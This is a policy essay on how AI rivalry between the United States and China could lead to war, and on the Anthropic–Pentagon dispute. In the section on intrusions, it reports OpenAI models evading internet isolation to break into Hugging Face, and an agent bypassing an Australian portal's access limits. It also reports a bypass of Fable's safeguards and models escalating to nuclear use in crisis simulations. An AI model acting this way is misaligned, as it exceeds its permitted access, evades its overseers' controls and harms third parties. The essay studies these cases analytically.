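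States can also misread small operations. Booth and Reddie explain that when a state finds malware in its systems, it often can't tell whether the intruder meant to spy, prepare for a later attack, or attack now. Demonstrating a cyberweapon also tends to make it useless. Both problems make it hard to send the clear, gradual signals that MAIM relies on.

Rehman and colleagues fear that the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's labs with near paranoia. Arnold describes how that balance could end in an attack. If each side expects to be attacked once it seems close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a government responding to the same fear by instead rushing out an unfinished and unsafe AGI before its rival can deploy one.

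Hendrycks and Khoja reject Rehman and colleagues' description of the threats as "unilateral and coercive" and say those words fit the state seeking dominance. On that view, sabotage would be self-defense. A frightened government may see it that way, but the other government would probably call its retaliation self-defense too.

### Whether to encourage it

If governments are inclined to sabotage each other's AI, whether anyone should encourage them depends on what would happen otherwise. Delaney compares three outcomes: sabotage escalates to nuclear war, sabotage leads to a long joint slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States builds superintelligence alone.

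He gives no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose a future led by the United States with AI under control is worth 100, a future shared with China is worth 90, and a future in which AI escaps control or the two countries fight a nuclear war is worth zero. If the chance of keeping control is 50 percent in a race and 80 percent after a slowdown, racing is worth 50 (50 percent of 100) and slowing down is worth 72 (80 percent of 90). Encouraging MAIM is then better as long as its chance of causing a nuclear war is below about 31 percent. If a nuclear war is worth minus 100 instead of zero, the limit falls to about 13 percent. If racing already offers a 75 percent chance of keeping control, racing is better even if MAIM carries no risk of war. People who disagree about MAIM may therefore be disagreeing about how hard it is to control AI.

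The two positions lead to opposite policies. Someone who prefers MAIM might build data centers in remote places and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see enough to stay calm and interfere without missiles. Someone who prefers an American lead would harden the data centers and promise severe retaliation. Delaney thinks both should support research on verification and AI safety, which would be useful either way.

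### RAND's alternatives

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose reducing the temptation to attack by making attacks less useful. Their plan relies on resilience and on countering new weapons, and it draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. Its purpose is to avoid disaster and leave American leaders with as many choices as possible. They state explicitly that it is not a way to win the race or to slow it.

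Mazarr's version, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI programs. He would combine these with better intelligence gathering, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and preparation across society for dangers such as AI-assisted terrorism. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for the commitments to achieve much alone.

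Mazarr's plan suits a world in which superintelligence arrives through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that nobody ever faces sudden defeat. He expects such a world, but concedes that a single profound threshold, which is what MAIM's supporters worry about, would change the situation. Resilience would still protect a country from sabotage and from many new weapons, but it offers no obvious way to stop a rival that is improving its AI a hundred times faster than anyone can adapt. If progress is gradual, however, governments that follow MAIM would risk war over a danger that better defenses could have handled.

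RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI. RAND uses it to study how players' beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what calms or destabilizes the contest. RAND presents the results of the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, which still need testing and don't yet show how likely sabotage is.

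### Attacks and plans in 2026

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The attack supports MAIM's assumption that data centers are large, fixed targets and hard to protect. It also shows that a state can damage them without having frontier AI of its own.

Iran's attacks on data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain don't show that states will attack to stop a rival's AI. Nothing suggests that Iran was trying to halt a training run or prevent an American superintelligence. Iran was already in a wider conflict with the United States, so it didn't face the hardest decision in MAIM, which is whether to start a conflict over a project that might become dangerous later. Its targets were also just across the Gulf, whereas most of the data centers that China would want to disable are across the Pacific, in a country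 with nuclear weapons.

Washington has begun to discuss similar operations of its own, though press accounts have made the discussion sound more advanced than it is. The CNAS study recommends rehearsing an intervention against Chinese AGI, and participants could conclude that intervening would be a mistake. As worded, neither this recommendation nor the one about stealing China's technology calls for a military strike.

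News reports about the study emphasized the range of possible measures, from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and physical force. According to one headline, Stokes was urging the United States to prepare extreme measures. In his quoted remarks, he talked about helping policymakers think through the particulars in advance, as their predecessors had worked backwards from nuclear science to nuclear policy. A Chinese official who saw only the headlines might mistake a study of whether an attack is feasible for a proposal to carry one out.

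## How smaller disputes could grow into war

A government can start a conflict deliberately, for example by bombing a rival's data center to stop a training run, but two governments can also end up in a war that neither chose. In inadvertent escalation, one side does something on purpose, such as holding a naval exercise or breaking into a computer network, without realizing that the other will treat it as a far more serious attack. In accidental escalation, the act itself is a mistake, as when a crew misreads an order or software does something nobody asked it to do.

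A government planning a preventive attack has weighed the costs, so a threat or a believable promise may change its mind. Threats do little to stop a smaller dispute from escalating into a war that nobody intends, and they can make the escalation worse by giving the other side more to misread. Clear communication and slower decisions help more. The two dangers can also combine, because a government that fears a rival is about to overtake it will tend to assume the worst about an ambiguous act.

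### Chip controls, smuggling and distillation

Washington has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, citing national security. The ways around these restrictions have caused further disputes, which The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) describes. In the best-known smuggling case, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with helping to send servers containing Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. He has pleaded not guilty. American lawmakers say that Chinese developers exploit a loophole by renting computing power in other countries, and Congress is considering a bill to close it. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that almost matched its leading American rivals, a White House official accused the company of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand.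 China's government disputes this.

The US government has also accused about half a dozen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba's AI unit, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Beijing says the accusations are unfounded. Developers routinely use distillation, so the dispute is about whether these companies had permission. It will be hard to settle because a distiller's questions to a model can look much like any other customer's, and the records that might prove the case belong to American companies that compete with the accused. The two governments haven't agreed on what counts as improper copying or how to gather evidence of it.

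Many in Washington see these disputes as matters of security as well as commerce. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues that the United States should judge Chinese models by what they can do rather than by how far they trail American ones, since a model able to run a cyber campaign is dangerous even if a better one exists. According to The Straits Times, Beijing has accused American AI labs of "malicious competition" and worries that Anthropic's Mythos model could serve as a cyberweapon against Chinese interests. A Chinese official who shares that worry could see chip controls as preparation for an attack rather than a defensive measure.

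Denying chips to China probably slows Chinese developers, though smuggling, rented chips and more efficient methods reduce the effect. The controls can also convince Beijing that it is under attack, however well they work, so controls that are easy to evade may cause as much resentment as strict ones while slowing China less.

Mueller compares a China losing the AI race to the Japan of 1941, which was also under an embargo. After the United States cut off its oil that summer, Japan had roughly two years' supply, and its leaders went to war while they still could. But chips, unlike oil, remain usable for years, and China makes some of its own. A chip embargo therefore gives China no deadline for acting, unless its leaders come to believe that AGI is close and that second place will be worthless.

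For this dispute to end in war, evasion would have to lead to tighter controls, tighter controls to retaliation, and retaliation to military force. The first two steps have largely happened. China used its dominance in critical minerals as leverage in the 2025 tariff dispute, and its restrictions on magnets have affected Tesla's humanoid robots. The step to force is by far the least likely. In four years, neither government has publicly responded to a trade measure with a military attack, and each can still hurt the other's industries without one.

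Washington could make that last step even less likely by stating what the controls are for and what would end them. China will find it harder to mistake them for an economic siege if they have a narrow military purpose and allow some civilian sales, as Washington has with Nvidia's H200. CNAS complains that as of June 2026 the United States had sanctioned no Chinese AI developers since 2024. That may be a gap in enforcement, but it also means those companies still have a reason to avoid sanctions.

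### Taiwan's chip factories

China had a reason to use force against Taiwan long before frontier AI existed, and most advanced AI chips now come from the island. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of these chips, including Nvidia's. It has begun production in Arizona, but American developers still depend heavily on Taiwan.

Some people think this dependence restrains China, and call the factories a "silicon shield". An invasion would probably stop production even if no bomb hit a factory, because the factories need foreign machines, imported chemicals and engineers who could flee or refuse to work. China could not expect to capture the industry intact, and the interruption would badly damage the world economy, on which Chinese exports depend. The United States also has more reason to defend Taiwan because the island supplies its most important industry.

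Others think the factories make military action more tempting to China, because they mostly supply its rival, the United States. American rules limit what Chinese developers can order from TSMC, so China would lose less if production stopped.

Some invented numbers show how large the temptation might be. Suppose American companies have 100 units of compute and add 50 a year, 45 of them from Taiwan. Chinese companies have 20 and add 10 a year, 2 of them from Taiwan. After two years of peace, the Americans have 200 units and the Chinese have 40, a ratio of 5 to 1. If a war closes Taiwan's factories at the start, the Americans have 110 after two years and the Chinese have 36, or about 3 to 1. Fighting the war has narrowed China's gap but not closed it.

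China would find it worthwhile to attack Taiwan to slow American AI only if it already thought that American AI would become decisive within a few years, and even then sabotage would be an easier way to cause delay. The argument for restraint is therefore stronger, but American policy can weaken it. Cutting China off from Taiwanese chips leaves it with less to lose from a war. Selling it some H200 chips, which TSMC also makes, increases its stake in avoiding one. Moving chip production to Arizona would make an attack on Taiwan less useful for slowing American AI, though it might also make Washington less willing to defend the island.

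A crisis over Taiwan would more likely begin with an election, an arms sale or a military exercise than with chips. AI could then make the crisis harder to control. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise about such a crisis with members of two congressional committees, and published the results in *Red Kraken*. The members played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing.

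In the scenario, set in the summer of 2027, Chinese forces had effectively quarantined the island, and American intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that the US military would need. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved newer digital weaknesses, such as false sensor readings or misleading instructions to AI systems. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens on it than its opponent did.

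The American players spread their defenses widely, while the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. It then attacked the software companies that shippers and the military both rely on, and finally corrupted the data planners used to schedule cargo. CSIS concludes that China would gain mainly from delay and uncertainty, while American leaders tried to work out whether it was signaling, preparing for war or already attacking.

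The exercise shows where a misreading might occur, since China could attack the ports to keep the United States out of a war and Washington could mistake the attack for the start of one. But one exercise can't show what Beijing would do, and the scoring rule favored an attacker who could concentrate its tokens after the defenders had spread theirs.

In this route, a quarantine leads to cyberattacks, Washington treats them as the start of a war, and the two countries' forces then fight directly. The quarantine is the least likely step, because Beijing would have to accept a serious risk of war to begin it. Once a quarantine was in place, each later step would be easier. Protecting the logistics software and practicing how to run ports manually when it fails would help, because a commander who can still move supplies has less reason to demand an immediate response.

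### Regional wars that draw in larger powers

The United States and China could also be drawn into a war that other countries started. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) describe three ways that civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside the direct rivalry between great powers could lead to a great-power war.

In the first, great powers back opposite sides, and an ally's commitments or an accidental clash pulls them in. Kempkey and colleagues express the danger as a product:

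R(war) × R(involvement) × R(escalation) × (1 − R(de-escalation)).

The expected number of great-power wars is the product of four terms: the rate of regional wars, the share that draw in great powers on opposite sides, the share of those that create pressure to escalate, and the share of those that leaders fail to contain. The paper gives no numerical estimates. If, for example, a decade brought ten regional wars, great powers joined opposite sides in 30 percent of them, half of those created pressure to escalate, and leaders contained 98 percent of that half, the expected number of great-power wars would be 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.03. If leaders contained only 94 percent, it would triple to 0.09. A small decline in leaders' ability to contain escalation can therefore matter as much as a tripling in the number of regional wars.

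The main evidence against this pathway is the Cold War, in which dozens of proxy wars were fought and none became a direct war between the superpowers. That record is reassuring, but it doesn't prove the risk was tiny. If each of 40 proxy wars had a 7 percent chance of escalating into a superpower war, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that none of them did.

Kempkey and colleagues argue that Cold War leaders were managing a high risk of war, sometimes barely. The 1973 war in the Middle East led the United States to raise the alert level of its forces. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week. Superpower leaders were protected by direct lines of communication, hours to decide, some distance from the forces they sponsored, and a shared sense of which acts might bring nuclear war. AI could weaken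 these protections if an autonomous weapon hit a great power's forces by mistake, or if faked videos made messages between capitals harder to trust.

Proxies can also prevent escalation, because a government that fights through others can deny its role and back down more easily. Russia used proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 until it invaded openly in 2022, and its confrontation with NATO was much more serious after the invasion. The paper cites the South China Sea as a present danger, because a clash between Chinese and Philippine vessels could trigger America's treaty obligation to defend the Philippines. It also says that India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time, but they had them in 1971, when the Soviet Union supported India and the United States supported Pakistan. That war ended without a superpower clash, so the example is less alarming than it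 first appears.

The second pathway is indirect. Regional wars change alliances, spread disinformation and normalize once-unacceptable practices, so a later crisis between great powers starts from a worse position. Military governments in the Sahel, for example, expelled French forces and then turned to Russia. Researchers counted 61 active conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946. The evidence that these effects lead to great-power war is thin. Much of the research on disinformation concerns conflict within countries, and Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that extending it to relations between great powers is a hypothesis.

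In the third pathway, armies test AI weapons in regional wars, and their rivals rush to match the results. Russia's Lancet drones have carried Nvidia modules that help them recognize targets, and a Ukrainian system was flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week in 2024. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange what they learn. Kempkey and colleagues think it almost certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but they leave open whether this makes a great-power war more likely. Cheap drones have caused ruinous losses in massed armored attacks in Ukraine, and weapons that favor defenders tend to discourage aggression.

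All three pathways depend most on the last step, in which great powers that support opposite sides start shooting at each other. Nuclear-armed governments have worked hard to avoid that. They could make it less likely by keeping autonomous weapons away from each other's forces and telling their allies in advance what they will not support. Kempkey and colleagues judge that the first pathway is somewhat likely to raise the chance of war, though perhaps only slightly.

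### Intrusions that nobody ordered

During the Cold War, a government that discovered an attack on its systems could assume that a person had intended it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. According to Fortune (2026), the attack lasted from July 9 to July 13 and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. ITPro reports that OpenAI acknowledged its models' role on July 21, after days of speculation. The twelve days between the start of the attack and this acknowledgment were nearly as long as the Cuban missile crisis, which lasted thirteen days.

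In an earlier cross-border intrusion, on June 18, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past the access restrictions of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI discovered this on August 11 and told the government on September 10, 84 days after the intrusion, by writing to a public mailbox, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Australian security agencies had not noticed the intrusion. The agent reached aggregate statistics and file names, and the government found no sign that it had seen personal information. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of agents getting into outside systems, according to Outlook India's *Australia Says OpenAI Agent Hacked Government Health Portal, Accessed Health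 Data Files*.

Neither incident came close to causing a conflict. Australia is an American ally, the data were not sensitive and nobody was expecting a war. An agent running on an American company's servers could do far more harm if it broke into a Chinese port or military supplier during a standoff over Taiwan. The Chinese government might trace the intrusion to the company and assume that the US government had ordered it, even if US officials did not know what had happened.

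A denial would help little by itself. Suppose Chinese analysts think an accident and an American operation are equally likely. Washington would deny involvement after every accident, but it might also do so after 80 percent of its operations. The denial should therefore lower the analysts' estimate of the chance of an operation only from 50 percent to about 44 percent. If Washington also handed over technical records that it could fake for only one operation in ten, the estimate would fall to 9 percent. The incident channel the two governments plan, which VOA describes, would therefore need to carry evidence as well as messages.

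Genuine accidents also give attackers an excuse. Once it is widely known that AI agents sometimes break into foreign systems unprompted, a government can blame its own attack on a runaway agent. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) list the inability to identify attackers with confidence as one way deterrence could fail, since attackers who expect to escape blame have little to fear. They add that a powerful AI outside anyone's control might be impossible to deter.

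An intrusion leads to war only if the victim notices it, blames the wrong party and retaliates with force before learning the truth. The final step is again the least likely. Governments have tolerated constant hacking for decades, and they usually investigate for weeks before responding. Developers could help by keeping records that an outsider can check and by reporting intrusions within hours. But a government that feared an imminent attack might not think it had time to investigate.

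### Less time to decide

AI is already speeding up conventional war. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) says that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran and used AI to synthesize intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the number above 10,000 in the first four weeks, or more than 350 a day. The latter article notes that nobody has linked AI to the decision to start that war. AI affected how fast the two sides fought once it had begun.

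Leaders could also have less time to make nuclear decisions. Governments have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to confirm a missile attack and decide how to respond. Boost-glide weapons, which maneuver around sensors with the help of AI, could cut that to less than ten minutes. People who must decide quickly tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later discarded them.

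AI Frontiers argues that no leader would let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, or blindly follow its advice. American law calls for a person to be involved in the decision, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should keep control of it. Researchers who examined more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from China's armed forces found none about nuclear decisions. Rendall and colleagues are less confident that every nuclear power will keep people in control. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch, and think automation might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground.

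Speed is most dangerous when leaders also misjudge who is winning. Before the First World War, many believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favored whoever attacked first. These technologies actually favored defenders, but that became clear only after the war had begun. According to AI Frontiers, there is a similar belief about AI today. Rendall and colleagues add that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy's hidden cyberattacks had already compromised its forces, so both sides would expect to win.

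### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Leaders might also ask AI for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers to see how they reason in a crisis. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which newer systems have since overtaken. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

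On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement, and neither model could see the other's choice until both had moved. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that this was an accident.

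| Model | Games won, no deadline | Games won, deadline | Reached the tactical nuclear level | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical nuclear level in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

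Deadlines had the most striking effect. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every time to the other models. In games with a deadline, the median of its highest moves rose from 175, just above nuclear signaling on Payne's scale, to 900, above the threat of a strategic strike. It reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule raised a lesser nuclear move to the maximum. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

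The share of games in which a model fired a weapon may be below 95 percent, because Payne counts every move at or above the tactical rung as tactical use, and some of the higher rungs are threats. The instructions also encouraged boldness. They gave one leader a reputation for unpredictability, and some scenarios included a warning that the players' opportunity might not come again. Each deadline came with its own scenario, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the change. The study had no human players for comparison, though Payne cites an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models acted more aggressively than national security experts.

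These results are poor evidence of what a government would do, because leaders will not let a chatbot make their decisions, but they are better evidence of how a model might advise them. An official could use a model to summarize reports and draft a list of options without giving it any authority. If the model tends to leave out concessions, the president may never see the one that would end the crisis, and the people overseeing the model would not notice what was missing. Payne tested models as players, so finding out whether this happens would require testing them as advisers. Staff could guard against it by requiring every list to include a way to back down, and by testing models under deadlines before relying on them.

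### How far existing restraints reach

RAND researchers Burdette, Mueller, Mitre and Hoak doubt that dangers of this kind will lead to a major war. They considered six theories in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, which RAND has summarized:

- A state that gains a large advantage from AI sees new opportunities for aggression.
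- A state attacks to prevent its rival from gaining such an advantage.
- AI reduces the human and material costs of war, so leaders become more willing to fight.
- AI disrupts the economy and society, and leaders start a conflict abroad to redirect public anger.
- An AI system takes military action that nobody intended.
- AI gives leaders wrong or overly hawkish advice.

The researchers find each unlikely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to contain crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight catches some mistakes. These restraints explain why the step from a dispute to open fighting is the least likely one in most of the routes above. An intrusion that nobody ordered, or bad advice, would lead to fighting only if all of these restraints failed.

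The restraints are less likely to prevent war across a series of crises than in a single one. If each serious crisis had a 1 percent chance of becoming a war, the chance of at least one war would be 18 percent over twenty crises and 33 percent over forty. If the chance in each crisis were a tenth as large, the totals would be about 2 and 4 percent. AI could therefore make war more likely by producing more crises, even if leaders handled each one as well as before. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, but preventing a crisis reduces the total risk in either case.

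## Conflict inside a state: governments, companies and coups

A government preparing for crises abroad wants AI that its armed forces can depend on, and in the United States private companies build that AI. In 2026 the Trump administration and Anthropic fought publicly over who decides what a military model may do. The dispute would matter even more if AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, because whoever commanded the AI might no longer need their consent.

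People tend to call the same act regulation, bullying or a power grab depending on whose side they take. In lawful regulation, a government limits what companies may do by using powers that a legislature gave it. In coercion, officials threaten a company with harm to make it give up something they can't simply order it to give up. In a seizure of power, a faction takes or keeps control of the state by disabling the people and institutions that could remove it. Three questions help to tell these apart:

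1. Does an existing law give the official this power?
2. Does the measure deal with the danger the official cites, or does it threaten an unrelated loss to make the company give in?
3. Can courts, legislators and voters still reverse the measure, and do officials obey them?

Lawful regulation passes on all three questions. Coercion fails on the second and often on the first, and a seizure of power fails on the third. An agency that exceeds its powers by mistake, and stops when a court orders it to, has broken the law without coercing anyone. A faction seeking power can begin with lawful steps, such as appointing loyal officials, so outsiders need to keep asking the third question.

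### The dispute over Claude

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in the fall of 2025 to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

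Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet run lethal autonomous weapons reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would do. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would protect Americans less than it seems to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the military makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

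The Pentagon's main argument was that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it. Commanders have good reason to want a different tool if they can't be sure the one they have will work during an operation.

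On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. That 1950 law lets presidents make companies put defense orders first. His threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

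The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. Hegseth then ordered the supply chain label and barred anyone who does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, his order would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue that year.

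Hegseth signed formal designations under two laws on March 3. On March 4, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Lin suspended the February orders and one of the designations on March 26. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined on April 8 to suspend the other designation while it considered the case.

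### Export controls on two models

Meanwhile, the government still wanted Anthropic's newest model. In April, Anthropic gave agencies access to Mythos, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it. But on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version for the general public. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

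Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to the Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, the model had identified software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other companies' public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

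The legal basis for the order was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had advised companies three times, most recently in 2014, that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. The department cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, yet the order applied to citizens of every foreign country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

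On June 26, the department let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the behavior described in Amazon's report. It had also agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if the company broke its commitments.

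OpenAI also faced restrictions that month. At the government's request, it delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and at first gave the model only to a small group of approved partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. These restrictions are evidence that the June order was more than a continuation of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic.

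### Two courts and two laws

On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after the February orders. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it while he was still negotiating the contract. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

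The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic on September 25. The court reviewed only the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from defense work, under a law with broader wording (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026).

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the armed forces code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
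| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts | Sabotage or subversion | Also "manipulating" a product, even with good motives |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck down the label and the wider ban | Upheld exclusion from defense work |

The judges in the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but thought motive didn't matter under the 2018 law. They reasoned that a company able to train restrictions into a model could enforce limits the Pentagon had never accepted. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes their worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson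 dissented. She thought Congress had passed the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept a secretary's demands or risk being labeled a threat to the country.

The majority identified a real problem, since a buyer can't fully inspect what a developer has trained into a model. But its reasoning could apply to almost any AI company, because it relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates, which is true of every developer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude after delivering it. The court also cited tasks that Claude had refused to perform for government users, although Anthropic later resolved those problems. A secretary who can apply the label to nearly any supplier has strong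 leverage in every later negotiation.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defense work. It can't enforce Hegseth's ban on unrelated business, and other agencies may still use Anthropic's products.

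| Act | Legal power | Fits the stated danger | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying AI from another company | Yes | Yes | Ordinary purchasing |
| The two threats of February 24 | Untested for the Defense Production Act | No, they rest on opposite claims | Coercion |
| Ban on contractors' unrelated business | No, according to Judge Lin | No | Coercion |
| Exclusion from defense work | Yes, by two votes to one | Disputed | Regulation if the majority is right, coercion if Henderson is |
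| June export controls | Doubtful | Partly | Improvised regulation that gave officials leverage |

None of these acts was a seizure of power. Anthropic could sue, judges appointed by presidents of both parties heard its case, and the government argued its position in court. If officials had kept enforcing the contractor ban after Judge Lin struck it down, the answer to the third question would have begun to change.

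The dispute is hard to settle partly because each side has a valid objection to the other. An unelected executive shouldn't decide how the armed forces fight, but whether AI may monitor the whole population shouldn't be up to the defense secretary alone. Congress could resolve much of the dispute by legislating limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Suppliers would then have less reason to put their own limits in contracts, and the Pentagon would know in advance what it could do.

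### Nationalization and state shareholdings

A government could also end such disputes by taking over the companies. Supporters of nationalization argue that a technology this powerful should belong to people voters can remove. A single public project might end the race among American companies, pool their chips and protect its research better than competing firms can. Others mainly want the public to share the profits. According to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company, and senior officials have reportedly had early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing.

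Adam Thierer, who wrote the R Street article, opposes all of these plans. He expects officials to start choosing which firms and technical methods to support, reducing competition and innovation, and he sees a threat to free speech. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. His argument about innovation won't persuade people who want AI to advance more slowly. The Anthropic dispute offers a better reason for caution, because a private company could refuse an order it thought dangerous and take the government to court, while the head of a state laboratory who refused would probably lose the job.

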